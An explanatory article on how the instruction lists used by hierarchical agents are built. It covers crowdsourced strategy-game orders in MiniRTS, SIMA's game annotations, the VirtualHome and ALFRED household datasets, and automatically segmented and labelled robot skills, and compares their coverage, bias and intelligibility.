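# Where an agent's instruction set comes from: crowdsourced annotation and automatically induced skill labels

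## What is an instruction inventory, and what has to be decided to build one?

An instruction inventory is a closed list of instructions, such as "pick up the knife" or "build a workshop", from which the upper level of a two-level agent chooses its next step. Such agents control robots, play strategy games and operate computers. They have two levels because their tasks are long. Making tea takes a robot thousands of motor commands, few of which mean anything on their own, so engineers have one model plan in steps such as "fill the kettle" and another produce the motor commands. Crowdworkers, people paid online to play games or describe household tasks, have written some inventories. Algorithms have extracted others from recordings of behaviour, and researchers have written others themselves.

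Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, named the upper level of their agent for the strategy game MiniRTS the instructor and the lower level the executor. Other papers speak of a controller or a planner and mean the instructor. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, write the pair as two probability distributions:

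I(m | o) and E(a | m, o)

Here o is the observation, which is whatever the agent can currently see of its situation; m is the message, that is, the instruction; and a is an action, such as closing a gripper. The upright bar reads "given". So I(m | o) is the probability that the instructor issues m when it sees o, and E(a | m, o) is the probability that the executor takes action a when it has received m and sees o. The executor needs both, since "pick up the mug" calls for different movements depending on where the mug stands. If M is the inventory and the instructor chooses afresh at every step, the whole agent takes action a with probability

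P(a | o) = Σ I(m | o) · E(a | m, o), summed over every m in M.

Whatever the agent does, it does by way of some entry in M.

One instruction usually stays in force for many actions. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021), the executor has a stop signal that returns control to the instructor. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (Chen, Fang and Liu, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picks an instruction for a robot arm, a policy called π0.5 carries it out in chunks of sixteen steps, and a small third model checks after each chunk whether the instruction has been completed. Episodes averaged 24.62 chunks and only 3.63 calls to Astra.

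### The closed list and its price

M need not be finite. An instructor that writes free text can issue any sentence, including ones that no executor can act on. If M is a fixed list, the instructor becomes a classifier that chooses from it. Hu and colleagues encode each listed instruction as a vector, take its dot product with a vector for the state of the game, and pass the scores through a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials over the whole list. Every listed instruction therefore has a probability above zero, and the instructor cannot issue a sentence outside the list.

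The output is therefore always grammatical if the entries are. Jacob and colleagues restricted their instructor to well-formed sentences to prevent syntactic drift, in which messages decay into strings that are no longer proper language. Semantic drift, in which training changes an instruction's effect so that it no longer matches the words, can still occur.

A closed list also lets a person read every entry before the agent runs, and lets a program check every output against the list. Chen and colleagues use such a check in a task where the arm drops coloured cubes into a bin. Astra may fill in one of three templates: pick up a cube of a given colour at a given point, put it into the bin, or press the button. The system checks the answer against the templates before the executor receives it. *Green-VLA* (2026) has similar templates, such as "pick [item] with [left/right] hand". Slots let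 a few templates produce many instructions by varying details such as colour and coordinates, but the set of verbs stays fixed.

An early robot system, SayCan, gives partial evidence on how much a closed inventory helps an agent perform. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, worried that a language model asked to fetch an apple might suggest a trip to the shop. They had the model score each skill on a fixed list, then multiplied each score by a learned estimate of whether the robot would succeed at that skill from where it stood. In a mock kitchen, this method produced a correct plan for 84% of 101 requests. Using the model's scores without the success estimates gave 67%, and letting the model write freely, then replacing each step with the nearest skill on the list, gave 74%. The fixed list therefore helped little by itself, but it made the multiplication possible,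 because a success estimate has to refer to a definite skill.

However, nobody can give a command that is not on the list. In the bin task of Chen and colleagues, for example, Astra cannot tell the arm to put a cube back on the table, because that task's list has no such instruction. Astra could easily phrase the request, and the templates for a neighbouring task, which uses the same executor, contain almost those words. Chen and colleagues count their per-task templates among the things that limit transfer to new tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *MobiAgent* that planning shrinks to "discrete selection from a predefined list" when each subtask has its own policy.

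Lengthening the list makes choosing from it harder. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes tests on libraries of 12 to 120 skills, arranged in groups of three near-synonyms. With about 60 skills or more, an agent that first chose a group and then a skill within it did substantially better than one that chose from the whole list. The groups were designed to match the confusable skills, so grouping may help less with an ordinary list.

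### One kitchen, two inventories

Suppose we have three trajectories from a robot, each the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one episode. A program and a person each turn them into an inventory. The program starts a new segment, a stretch treated as one skill, whenever the gripper closes or opens, and names the segment after the object in the gripper and where that object ends up. The person starts a new segment only where one household job ends and another begins. We will call the program's inventory the grip list and the person's inventory the job list.

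| What the robot does | Grip list | Job list |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up a mug, holds it under a running tap, sets it on the rack | pick up the mug; put the mug on the rack | rinse the mug |
| Picks up a knife, slices the tomato on the board, lays the knife on the counter | pick up the knife; put the knife on the counter | slice the tomato |
| Opens the fridge, takes out a tomato, sets it on the board, closes the fridge | grip the fridge handle; open the fridge; pick up the tomato; put the tomato on the board; grip the fridge handle; close the fridge | fetch the tomato |

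Both lists accurately describe the same three recordings, but they suit different requests. Suppose someone asks for the tomato in the fridge, sliced. With the job list, the instructor needs two steps, "fetch the tomato" and "slice the tomato". With the grip list, it can have the tomato brought to the board and the knife picked up, but it can't ask for the slicing because no entry mentions it. Now suppose someone has left the fridge open. With the grip list, the instructor issues "grip the fridge handle" and "close the fridge". With the job list, it can get the fridge closed only by having a tomato fetched.

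### Cutting, naming and keeping

The two lists differ, or could have differed, in three decisions: where to cut behaviour into segments, what label to attach to each segment, and which entries to keep. Every inventory depends on all three, even if its makers noticed making only one. People, hand-written programs and learned models can each make any of these decisions, and many current systems combine people, programs and models.

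Rinsing and slicing dropped out of the grip list when the recording was split into segments, because the gripper stayed shut throughout. Real systems also split recordings this way. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses a fixed rule to split each demonstration at its gripper events into seven kinds of segment, including grasp, carry, place and release. In *RoboAtom*, a collection of 1.45 million robot trajectories, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) start a new segment only when the dominant skill changes, and include reaching and repositioning in the neighbouring segment. Their rule would split the knife recording into three segments (pick, cut, place), while the grip list has two and the job list one. People also vary in how they split recordings. Wei, Wang and colleagues found that some segments in an older dataset, RH20T, combined several rounds of picking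 and placing blocks of different colours.

*Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that behaviour has natural boundaries that a good enough detector will find. The method marks a boundary wherever one action differs sharply from the one before. On one set of recorded computer sessions, it found 80% of the true boundaries, but only 42% of the boundaries it marked were true ones, since people also click, scroll and paste in the middle of a single routine. With the same threshold, it found 10% of the true boundaries in recordings from WebArena, a set of test websites. A different threshold would have done far better there, but choosing it required the boundary labels that the method was supposed to supply.

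The choice of names affects which instructions the instructor can give. If the program that made the grip list had written "put [object] on [place]" instead of three separate entries, the instructor could tell the executor to put the mug on the board, which no recording shows and the executor might not be able to do. Names can also merge actions that are separate in the recordings. Wei and colleagues file "Unfold" under "Fold" and "Unscrew" under "Screw", so an instructor that had only those category names could not specify one without risking the other. In their own robot experiments, the executor also receives a short description that keeps the original verb, which preserves the difference. Some methods give the instructor numbered skill codes instead of names.

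Choosing which instructions to keep usually means dropping the rare ones. With slots, the grip list's ten segments include "pick up [object]" three times, "put [object] on [place]" three times, "grip the fridge handle" twice, and opening and closing the fridge once each. A designer who keeps only instructions that occur at least twice retains three entries, which cover 80% of the segments. But the robot can no longer be told to open the fridge, so it can't get the tomato out.

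Wei and colleagues have 29 skill categories but use only 15 to train and test their automatic annotator. Those 15 cover 99.2% of 6.88 million segments. The other 14 include Cut, Peel, Stir and Wash, so an agent limited to the shorter list would have no instruction for many cooking tasks, such as slicing a tomato. Wei and colleagues left the rare categories out because they are hard to distinguish from similar ones and sources label them inconsistently. All 29 remain in the published data.

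Skills can also be selected by tests other than frequency. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, a new skill has to reproduce the same segment in at least one of up to three other demonstrations in which the object is at least 5 cm from its original position. This check removes skills that only replay a recording, and the skills that pass become the frozen skill set.

Liu and colleagues use models to make all three decisions. A vision-language model, which takes in video and produces text, cuts the recordings into clips and describes each one. A second vision-language model checks the clips and sends bad ones back. A language model then groups the descriptions, sets the number of groups, and gives each group a standard name. Clips the robot records later go into the existing groups, so a behaviour that first appears while the robot is in use gets an existing name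 or no name, much as it would with a list written by hand.

An inventory's length depends on so many choices that it is a poor measure of the behaviour the inventory describes. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues, AgiBot World Beta, a dataset of real-robot recordings, has 77 skills for 217 tasks, while another, RoboInter-Data, has 15 skills for 232 tasks.

The older method is for researchers to write the list themselves. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) traces the case for it to the options framework of 1999, where predefined multi-step actions, called options, greatly reduced the experience an agent needed to learn. Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 kitchen skills, spanning seven families and 17 objects, and the robot framework in *Cortex* (2026) still uses this method, planning over 32 standard skills. With a handwritten list, the skills are named first and the agent must then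 be made able to perform them. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, the instructor planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed a third of them. They called the range and capabilities of the skills the system's "primary bottleneck". Hu and colleagues had objected earlier that specifying such actions by hand takes expertise in each new domain and limits how widely the method can be used. That objection is a large part of why researchers turned to crowdworkers and algorithms.

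### What to ask of an inventory

Any instruction list can be judged on its coverage, bias and intelligibility. Coverage is the share of behaviours for which the list has an entry, counted over either the behaviours people need or those they have demonstrated. The two shares can differ widely, as the example of the fridge that nobody can open shows. Bias is a lean that comes from how the list was made. A program that tracks the gripper will favour carrying objects over using them, while a person will favour whatever has a familiar household name. Intelligibility is whether someone who reads an entry can predict what the agent will do. In RoboAtom, "Move" refers only to driving the robot's base across the floor, never to moving its arm, which few readers would guess. A worse case is the grip list's entry "put the knife on the counter", which comes from a single segment in which the robot first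 slices a tomato.

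## How do players' commands in a strategy game become a fixed list?

Every instruction in the list used by Hu and colleagues' MiniRTS agent is an order that one crowdworker typed to another during a game. The researchers collected tens of thousands of these orders and kept the most common ones as the fixed list.

In MiniRTS, peasants mine minerals, which the player uses to construct buildings that produce soldiers. Spearmen do well against cavalry, cavalry against swordsmen, and swordsmen against spearmen. Only archers and guard towers can attack dragons. Much of the map stays hidden until a unit explores it, so a player has to find out what the opponent is building and respond in time. An order as short as "Build 3 archers" can therefore reflect a strategic decision.

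### Two people, one army

Hu and colleagues used two crowdworkers for each game and assigned their roles at random. One gave orders in any words they liked and could pause the game to think, but could not move units. The other moved the units with a mouse and could ask for a new order or a clarification. Both saw the same parts of the map. The first player was responsible for winning and the second had to carry out even bad orders, so the first had to convey the whole plan in typed text.

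The players' opponent was a program that followed one of six strategies, chosen at random and unknown to the players. In one, the program sends a small army of a single unit type. In another, it scouts first and trains whatever beats the army it finds. In a third, it builds guard towers next to the players' town hall.

Hu and colleagues collected 5,392 games this way, with 76,045 instructions, of which 50,669 were distinct. The human teams won 58.6% of their games. An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, each leading to roughly seven low-level actions. The average instruction was about 6.4 words long. Hu and colleagues report 9.54 because they divided the total word count by the number of distinct instructions.

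The 50,669 distinct instructions represent far fewer different ideas, because instructions that differ by even one character are counted separately. "Build a workshop" and "Build workshop" are two instructions, and a misspelling such as "calvary" creates another.

### How the researchers checked the players

New players first received a manual, which they could consult before and during the game, and recordings of earlier games. They then practised in the unit-moving role, following a bot's prewritten instructions for a simple strategy. Scripts used pattern matching to compare their actions with the instructions. For example, if the bot said "build a barrack", the script looked for the action that builds one. Players who did not reach the required standard within five games could not continue, and Hu and colleagues deleted their games.

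The checks continued once players were working in pairs. The player giving orders could send a warning when their partner did not follow an order precisely. Hu and colleagues kept a profile of each player. It recorded warnings and pattern-matching results for players following orders, and win rate, number of orders and variety of orders for players giving them. They used the profiles to exclude poor players and match good ones with stronger opponents. Rewarding variety is one of several ways the set-up may have slanted the commands.

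Finally, Hu and colleagues removed every game with fewer than three instructions or fewer than 25 low-level actions. They also threw away everything from the early rounds, which they had used to improve the game.

Pattern matching works best on orders that name a visible result. A script can easily check whether a player has built a barrack. It would have much more trouble with "Use it as a lure to kill them", another order from the dataset, because the script would have to identify what "it" refers to and recognize luring. For such orders, the main safeguard was the other player's warning.

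### Keeping the most frequent strings

To get a fixed list, Hu and colleagues ranked the instructions by how often players had typed them and kept the top N, trying N = 50, 250 and 500. The most common instruction was "Attack", with 527 uses, followed by "Send all peasants to mine" with 471 and "Build a workshop" with 414. The counts fell quickly, to 69 for the 50th instruction, "Start mining", and 41 for the 100th, "Attack the peasant".

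This procedure takes no account of meaning, so the top 100 contains four entries for the same order: "Build a workshop", "Build workshop", "Make a workshop" and "Create a workshop". Five more entries are requests for a dragon. Rewordings of common orders can push rare but useful ones off the list. Players typed "If attacked retreat south" and "Send all but 1 peasant to mine", but none of the top 100 entries contains a condition, an exception or a compass direction. A list of 500 keeps about 1% of the distinct strings, but a larger share of all the orders players gave.

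The list restricts only the instructor. The executor learns from the full range of human orders, including those the instructor can never issue. An order on the list can still be useless at a given moment. Hu and colleagues saw their instructor order attacks with units it did not have, and the executor then played badly.

### Three ways to represent an entry

Hu and colleagues tested three ways of turning an instruction into the vector that the instructor compares with the state of the game.

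A one-hot encoder gives every instruction a separate vector, so "Build 2 archers" is no closer to "Build 3 archers" than to "Retreat". A bag-of-words encoder adds up a vector for each word, which makes the two archer orders similar. However, it ignores word order and cannot distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon". A recurrent encoder processes the words in sequence, updating its vector after each one, and can therefore represent both the words and their order.

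The choice of encoder also determines how much of the human data the instructor can learn from. Suppose that s is the vector for the game state, v(m) is the vector for an instruction m, and m* is the order that the human player gave in that state. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log [ exp(v(m*) · s) / Σ exp(v(m) · s) ], summed over every m in C

C is the set of candidates, and the loss is small when the human's order scores much higher than the others. With the one-hot encoder, C is the list of N instructions. If the human's order is not on the list, Hu and colleagues set this loss to zero, so the instructor learns nothing from that example about which order to give.

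The other two encoders can produce a vector for any sentence. For them, C contains the N listed instructions, M others drawn at random from the data, and always the human's own order. If a player typed "Send one catapult to attack the northern guard tower", which is not on the list, a recurrent instructor still learns to score that sentence highly in that situation. This changes its vectors for the words "catapult", "attack" and "tower", which also appear in listed entries such as "Attack town hall" and "Build a catapult". The instructor can never issue the player's sentence, but training on it affects how the instructor chooses among the listed ones. Sampling at random avoids having to score some 40,000 distinct instructions at every step.

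### Longer lists and win rates

Hu and colleagues paired each instructor with the same recurrent executor and played each pair against an agent that imitated human actions without using instructions. The table gives the percentage of games each pair won.

| Instructor | N = 50 | N = 250 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 44.6 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| Bag-of-words | 41.3 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Recurrent | 47.8 | 55.4 | 57.9 |

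Some games end in a draw, so an agent can break even while winning less than half its games. The agent without instructions wins 41.2% and loses 40.7% of its games against a copy of itself. The one-hot instructor with 500 entries does barely better, winning 43.1% and losing 41.1%. The recurrent instructor with the same 500 entries wins 57.9% and loses 30.5%.

A longer list gives the instructor more commands to choose from, but each added entry is rarer than the ones before it. Entries beyond the 100th have at most 41 examples each, and the one-hot instructor has to learn when to use each entry from those examples alone. It also has to learn "Make dragon" and "Build a dragon" as unrelated commands. The recurrent instructor has been trained on thousands of other sentences containing "make", "build" and "dragon", so it can learn a rare entry made of familiar words from few examples. This probably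 explains why the last 250 entries helped the recurrent instructor and hurt the one-hot instructor.

The one-hot instructor improved when the list grew from 50 to 250 entries, perhaps partly because a longer list contains more of the orders that humans gave, so fewer training examples go unused. By 500, the difficulty of learning so many separate entries seems to have outweighed that benefit.

The recurrent and bag-of-words instructors also learned from orders outside the list. The experiment does not show how much of their lead came from this extra data and how much from sharing words among the listed entries. Hu and colleagues give margins of error for how well the models predicted human orders but not for the win rates, so the bag-of-words instructor's drop from 51.5% to 50.5% may be due to chance. Its results suggest only that shared words, without word order, were enough to avoid the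 one-hot instructor's decline.

The executor also benefits from the structure that instructions share. With the recurrent instructor and 500 entries, the agent won 49.6% of its games when the executor used one-hot vectors, 54.2% with bag-of-words and 57.9% with a recurrent encoder. The executor also needs earlier orders, since one such as "keep scouting" remains in force after the next arrives. When Hu and colleagues gave it only the latest instruction instead of the usual five most recent, the win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%.

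They also trained an instructor to write orders word by word, but restricted it to the same list for the comparison. With 500 entries on the list, it won 54.8% of games, slightly less than the recurrent instructor that chose whole sentences. Learning to write word by word therefore brought no advantage in this test, where the instructor could not use sentences of its own.

Jacob and colleagues later reused the 500-entry list when they trained the instructor and executor together on wins and losses, a method that can cause semantic drift. In *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a pretrained language model replaces the instructor and tells an already trained MiniRTS agent which units to build. Its prompt draws on the enemy's true units and the chart of which unit beats which, giving it an advantage over Hu and colleagues' players, who had to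 scout.

### SIMA: commands without a closed list

Google DeepMind's SIMA project uses human commands without limiting them to a closed list. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language in several commercial 3D games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. It plays from the images on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. SIMA corresponds to an executor, since a human user decides what it should do next, mostly in steps that take less than about ten seconds.

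People supplied the instructions in SIMA's training data in two ways. In the first, which resembles MiniRTS, one player told another what to do while both watched the same view. In the second, called hindsight labelling, a single person played freely, and someone later described the recorded behaviour as if the description had been the command. Hindsight labelling needs fewer people during play, but the instructions had no influence on what the player did. Abi Raad and colleagues then used heuristics to filter out poor recordings.

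Abi Raad and colleagues grouped the instructions into categories such as navigation and object manipulation, but only to describe the data. For testing, they used a fixed list of 1,485 tasks across seven environments, which they built partly from frequent English verbs and verbs that came up during play.

On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time. Experienced human players succeeded 60% of the time under the same strict judges, who failed anyone who did something irrelevant first. A version of SIMA trained and tested without language succeeded 11% of the time. Unlike the MiniRTS agent without instructions, which still had the goal of winning the game, this version was given no information about the task. Its 11% therefore measures how often plausible behaviour happens to match what someone asked for.

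SIMA still had a list-like limit: it could follow only instructions within the annotators' vocabulary, because it had learned language solely from the annotated gameplay. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) describe this in *SIMA 2* as one of the original agent's main constraints. They removed it by building the new agent on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which already had a far larger vocabulary than the players had used. SIMA 2 can go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato" and follow orders in French or German, although its gameplay training was in English.

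### Who wrote the instructions for SIMA 2

Recordings of human play still make up most of SIMA 2's training data, but Gemini now writes some of the text at almost every stage.

| Text | Written by |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of free play, added afterwards | The person who played |
| Live orders during play | A second person watching the game |
| Main body of tasks for reinforcement learning | People placed in random game situations and asked what could be done there |
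| Additional labels for recorded play | Gemini |
| Reasoning and dialogue for a small set of good recordings | Gemini Pro |
| Practice tasks in unfamiliar games | Gemini |
| Step-by-step orders in the two-level version | Gemini Pro |

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Bolton and colleagues added to the human suggestions by running automatic success checks on the recordings of human play. Each time a check detected a completed goal, they created a new task by pairing that goal with a slightly earlier moment in the same game. They then removed tasks that a person could not finish in the time allowed.

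The agent in the last row of the table has two levels, like the MiniRTS agent. At intervals, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and writes the next instruction, which SIMA 2 carries out. Gemini Pro isn't restricted to a fixed list of instructions. Bolton and colleagues present this version through examples, such as building a campfire from a diagram, so it is hard to say how often Gemini Pro writes instructions that SIMA 2 can't carry out.

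SIMA 2 roughly doubled the original agent's success rate in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which was not part of its gameplay training, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the original. Models at that time could word an instruction much more easily than they could carry it out, so SIMA 2 still needed the gameplay recordings despite Gemini's knowledge. Without gameplay training, Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0% of tasks in the training games, and the smaller model underlying SIMA 2 succeeded at 3.2%.

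Gemini's practice tasks let SIMA 2 improve without further human play. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen in training, Gemini proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the current situation, and another Gemini model scored the attempts from 0 to 100. When the first model was told which skills were weak, it could set more tasks that used them. For example, SIMA 2 had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu and learned to use it this way.

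A model that sets the tasks and a related model that marks them could share blind spots. Bolton and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. They also tested the agent that had practised by having a person give it orders. It built a shelter within an hour and got considerably further through the game than SIMA 2 had without practice.

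### Annotation in 2026

By 2026, a model could write nearly all the instructions for gameplay recorded by people. For *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had 100 experienced players record 5,000 hours of play in 21 games. A vision-language model then wrote 6,184,036 distinct instructions, about 80 times the total number in MiniRTS. Just over 96% describe operations lasting one to five seconds, and the rest describe goals lasting one to two minutes or strategies lasting five to eight minutes. In MiniRTS, players gave a new order when they thought one was needed, a little less than once a minute.

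Researchers have also returned to closed lists, now using them to group free-text descriptions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AceAction-5M* that fixed time ranges can split a long goal or merge several short ones. Their model starts a new segment when the player's objective or target changes, and gives each segment one of 43 researcher-defined skill categories and a free-text description. Two fights can therefore share a category while their descriptions name different opponents. This avoids the problem of the four workshop entries, because new wording does not create a new category.

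Quality control has changed along with the way instructions are written. Two further models check every sample in AceAction-5M against the video and the recorded key presses, and either can reject it. Human reviewers then looked at 500 of the surviving trajectories, out of more than five million episodes, and passed 95.8% in their individual assessments. These checks test whether the words fit behaviour that was already recorded, whereas the checks in MiniRTS tested whether people had obeyed an existing order.

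A third approach needs no human play. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent receives a description of a skill, such as aiming at moving targets, and writes a small game, the instructions, a program that plays the game expertly, and a test of success. As in MiniRTS, the instruction exists before the behaviour. The researchers use pairs of tasks that share a scene to check that success depends on the instruction. If the instruction is to shoot all the red targets, shooting all the blue ones must count as failure. People still decide which skills the games should teach, based on a survey of popular games and existing tests.

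After training on 150.3 hours of this material, a small model called Script2Play completed 69.6% of tasks on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tests. The best earlier specialised model completed 64.5% after training on about 22,000 hours of gameplay. In the same comparison, Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model with no training specifically for game control, completed 82.7%.

Some agents now need hardly any commands from people. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents one goal, defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents made their own plans, coordinated through the game's chat and used an existing software library to write 2,783 programs that controlled their characters. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

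## How are household instructions collected from crowdworkers?

Crowdworkers have written household instructions in three ways: by thinking up activities, by describing videos of a simulated robot following a computer-generated plan, and by describing recordings of robots that had not been given a specific task. Crowdworkers who think up an activity choose the task, the steps and the words, while those who describe what a robot did may choose only the words.

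### Thinking up activities

For *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) wanted a large collection of household activities that a robot or simulated character could carry out. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked each one to think of a common activity, name it and describe it in detail. To get a wide range of activities, they also told each worker which room the activity should start in, chosen at random from eight, including a kitchen, a bathroom and a home office.

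The workers wrote descriptions as they would for a friend, leaving out whatever a person would take for granted. For example, "watch it from the sofa" leaves out sitting down, a step a robot needs to be told. In a second stage, workers therefore turned the descriptions into programs that spelled out every step. They built the programs from blocks in an interface adapted from Scratch, a programming language for children. Each block holds one action and has slots for objects. One program for watching television has five blocks: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on it, and watch the television.

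Workers chose from a closed list of 77 blocks, which Puig and colleagues had compiled by counting the verbs in the workers' descriptions. The MiniRTS list consists of whole sentences, but here workers used the same "grab" block whether the object was a cup, a book or a towel. If no block fitted, they could type the step in their own words in a special block, which showed the researchers what to add to the list.

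These special blocks also give a rough measure of how well the list of blocks covered the tasks. Workers wrote programs for 1,703 of the 1,814 descriptions, and Puig and colleagues removed 446 of those programs, about 26%, because they contained special blocks. Each removed program had at least one step for which the worker had found no suitable block, even though the list came from the same descriptions. Some workers may have overlooked the right block. Either way, the published programs make the list look more complete than it was, because they exclude the programs that didn't fit.

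Puig and colleagues combined the remaining 1,257 programs with 1,564 that workers wrote for tasks the researchers had selected. The resulting 2,821 programs average 11.6 steps and use 75 actions and 308 kinds of object. Other workers rated a sample of 100 programs and judged that 64% were complete, 28% lacked a minor step, and 8% lacked a crucial one, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

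Two people's programs for the same activity often had little in common. Puig and colleagues measured this by finding the longest series of steps that two programs share in the same order, then dividing its length by the length of the longer program. The average was 0.40 for watching television, 0.26 for making coffee and 0.04 for cleaning. An inventory entry called "clean" would therefore specify very little about which steps an executor should take.

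Puig and colleagues animated only the 12 most frequent actions in their simulator, including walking, grabbing, opening and sitting. Most of the workers' programs also required other actions, so they could not run.

### Describing a planner's work

Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, left the choice of behaviour to a symbolic planner. This is a program that receives a description of a room, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The goals came from seven templates:

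- put an object somewhere
- put two objects of the same kind somewhere
- put an object in a container and move both
- clean an object and put it somewhere
- heat an object and put it somewhere
- cool an object and put it somewhere
- examine an object under a lamp

Another program filled in the objects, the destination and the room. For each of 2,685 combinations, the planner produced three demonstrations with different starting positions. This gave 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 actions each.

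The planner also determined where each segment starts and ends. Its plans consist of sub-goals, such as walking to a knife or picking it up, and each sub-goal became one segment. Once the robot stands in front of the microwave, everything it does to heat a slice of potato, including taking the slice out again, belongs to a single segment. Tasks have 7.5 segments on average.

Workers watched a video of each demonstration, with coloured bars under the timeline marking the segments. The researchers asked them to tell a "smart robot" how to do what the video showed. Workers wrote an instruction for each segment and a sentence summarizing the goal, but they did not choose the segment boundaries. At least three workers described each demonstration. Each of the 25,743 directives is one worker's full text for a demonstration, and together they contain roughly 190,000 single instructions.

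### Finding the odd one out

Shridhar and colleagues checked the directives by showing other workers the three texts written for a demonstration, but not its video. The workers decided whether all three described the same actions and, if not, which differed most. At least two people judged each set, and a third could break a tie. If a majority picked the same text, the researchers deleted it and had someone else write a replacement. Rejected texts typically named the wrong object, such as an egg instead of a potato, or gave a wrong direction.

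This check cost much less than writing the directives. Workers received $0.70 for writing a directive and $0.35 for comparing five sets of three. For each demonstration, three directives therefore cost $2.10, and having two people compare them cost $0.14. For the whole dataset, that comes to about $18,000 for writing and $1,100 for checking, before replacements, tie-breaks and any fees.

But the check measures agreement, not accuracy. If all three workers mistake a potato for an egg, their texts agree and pass. If only two do, the third worker's correct text is the one that disagrees, and the people comparing the texts can't tell that it's right because they haven't seen the object.

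A separate test gives better evidence that the directives were accurate. Five people tried to follow 100 of them in the simulator, using a keyboard and mouse, and completed 91% of the tasks. This test may still miss small errors, because a person who reads "egg" but finds only a potato can guess what the writer meant.

### Three accounts of one potato

*Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) reprints the three directives that workers wrote for an ALFRED video in which the robot slices a potato, heats a slice and puts it on a counter. Each worker wrote eleven sentences, one per segment of the video, but the directives differ in length, at about 125, 96 and 148 words.

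| Segment | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the table | "turn left to face round table with tablecloth" | "move to the table" | "go to face the gray table" |
| Pick up the knife | "the yellow-handled knife" | "the knife" | "the knife from in between the lettuce and the apple" |
| Put down the knife | "on the table" | "on the counter near the soap container" | "in front of the soap dispenser" |
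| Heat the slice | "Put potato in microwave, cook it" | "cook it, pick it back up" | "Cook the potato slice in the microwave" |
| Put down the slice | "in front of the blue plate" | "on the counter" | "in front of the blue plate" |

Worker 2 gives just enough detail for a robot that already knows the kitchen. Worker 3 uses nearby objects, such as lettuce, as landmarks, which helps if there are two knives but makes the sentence useless in a kitchen without lettuce. Worker 1 describes most of the turns but seems to have mistakenly written that the knife goes on the "table". Worker 1's previous sentence has the robot turning to face the counter, and the other two workers put the knife on the counter. Shridhar and colleagues still include this text among their published examples. Lindes and Skiker later had ChatGPT rewrite the texts as short commands, and its version also put the knife on the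 table. Neither ChatGPT nor the workers who compared the texts had a video to check.

In another of Shridhar and colleagues' examples, workers call the same cloth a "rag", a "pink towel" and a "red cloth". One worker summarized that task as "Clean a red cloth", leaving out that the cloth has to go back on the rack. In a third example, workers describe two pencils going into a "cabinet", a "drawer" or a "stand".

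If a designer made an inventory by keeping the most frequent sentences, as Hu and colleagues did, most of these details would disappear. The planner's sub-goals provide a much shorter list. Shridhar and colleagues report results for eight kinds: go to, pick up, put, slice, clean, heat, cool and toggle. The workers' sentences supply different ways of expressing the entries on this list but did not determine what the entries are.

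### Describing whatever the robot did

In hindsight labelling, which also supplied some of SIMA's instructions, workers write instructions for behaviour that was recorded without any. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, used about seven hours of recordings in which people freely controlled a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, three buttons and a block. The researchers randomly selected 10,000 windows of one to two seconds and showed each to a worker as a looping clip, along with its first and last frames. They asked the worker, "How do I go from start to finish?"

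Lynch and Sermanet tried collecting several descriptions of each clip but settled on one, because workers struggled to describe simple movements in different ways and the same budget covered fewer clips. They wanted instructions like "open the drawer", without details of where the fingers go, so they told workers to describe only the main actions, as if instructing another person to produce a similar video.

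A random window can start or end anywhere, so some clips contain the end of one action and the beginning of another. This produced labels such as "slightly pull the drawer and then reach for its handle", as well as "do nothing". The 10,000 labelled windows were about 0.1% of the total. The agent learned most of its control from the unlabelled windows, using the last frame of each as the goal.

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, collected labels for 3,000 recordings of a real robot arm learning by trial and error. The arm had often failed, and the researchers told workers to describe only what it managed to do. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, for example, they could write "Reach to the marker". A failure at one task thus became a success at an easier one. This rule probably helps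 explain why 12 of the 25 most common labels begin with "reach", including "reach the stapler", though few people would want a household robot to reach for a stapler without doing anything else.

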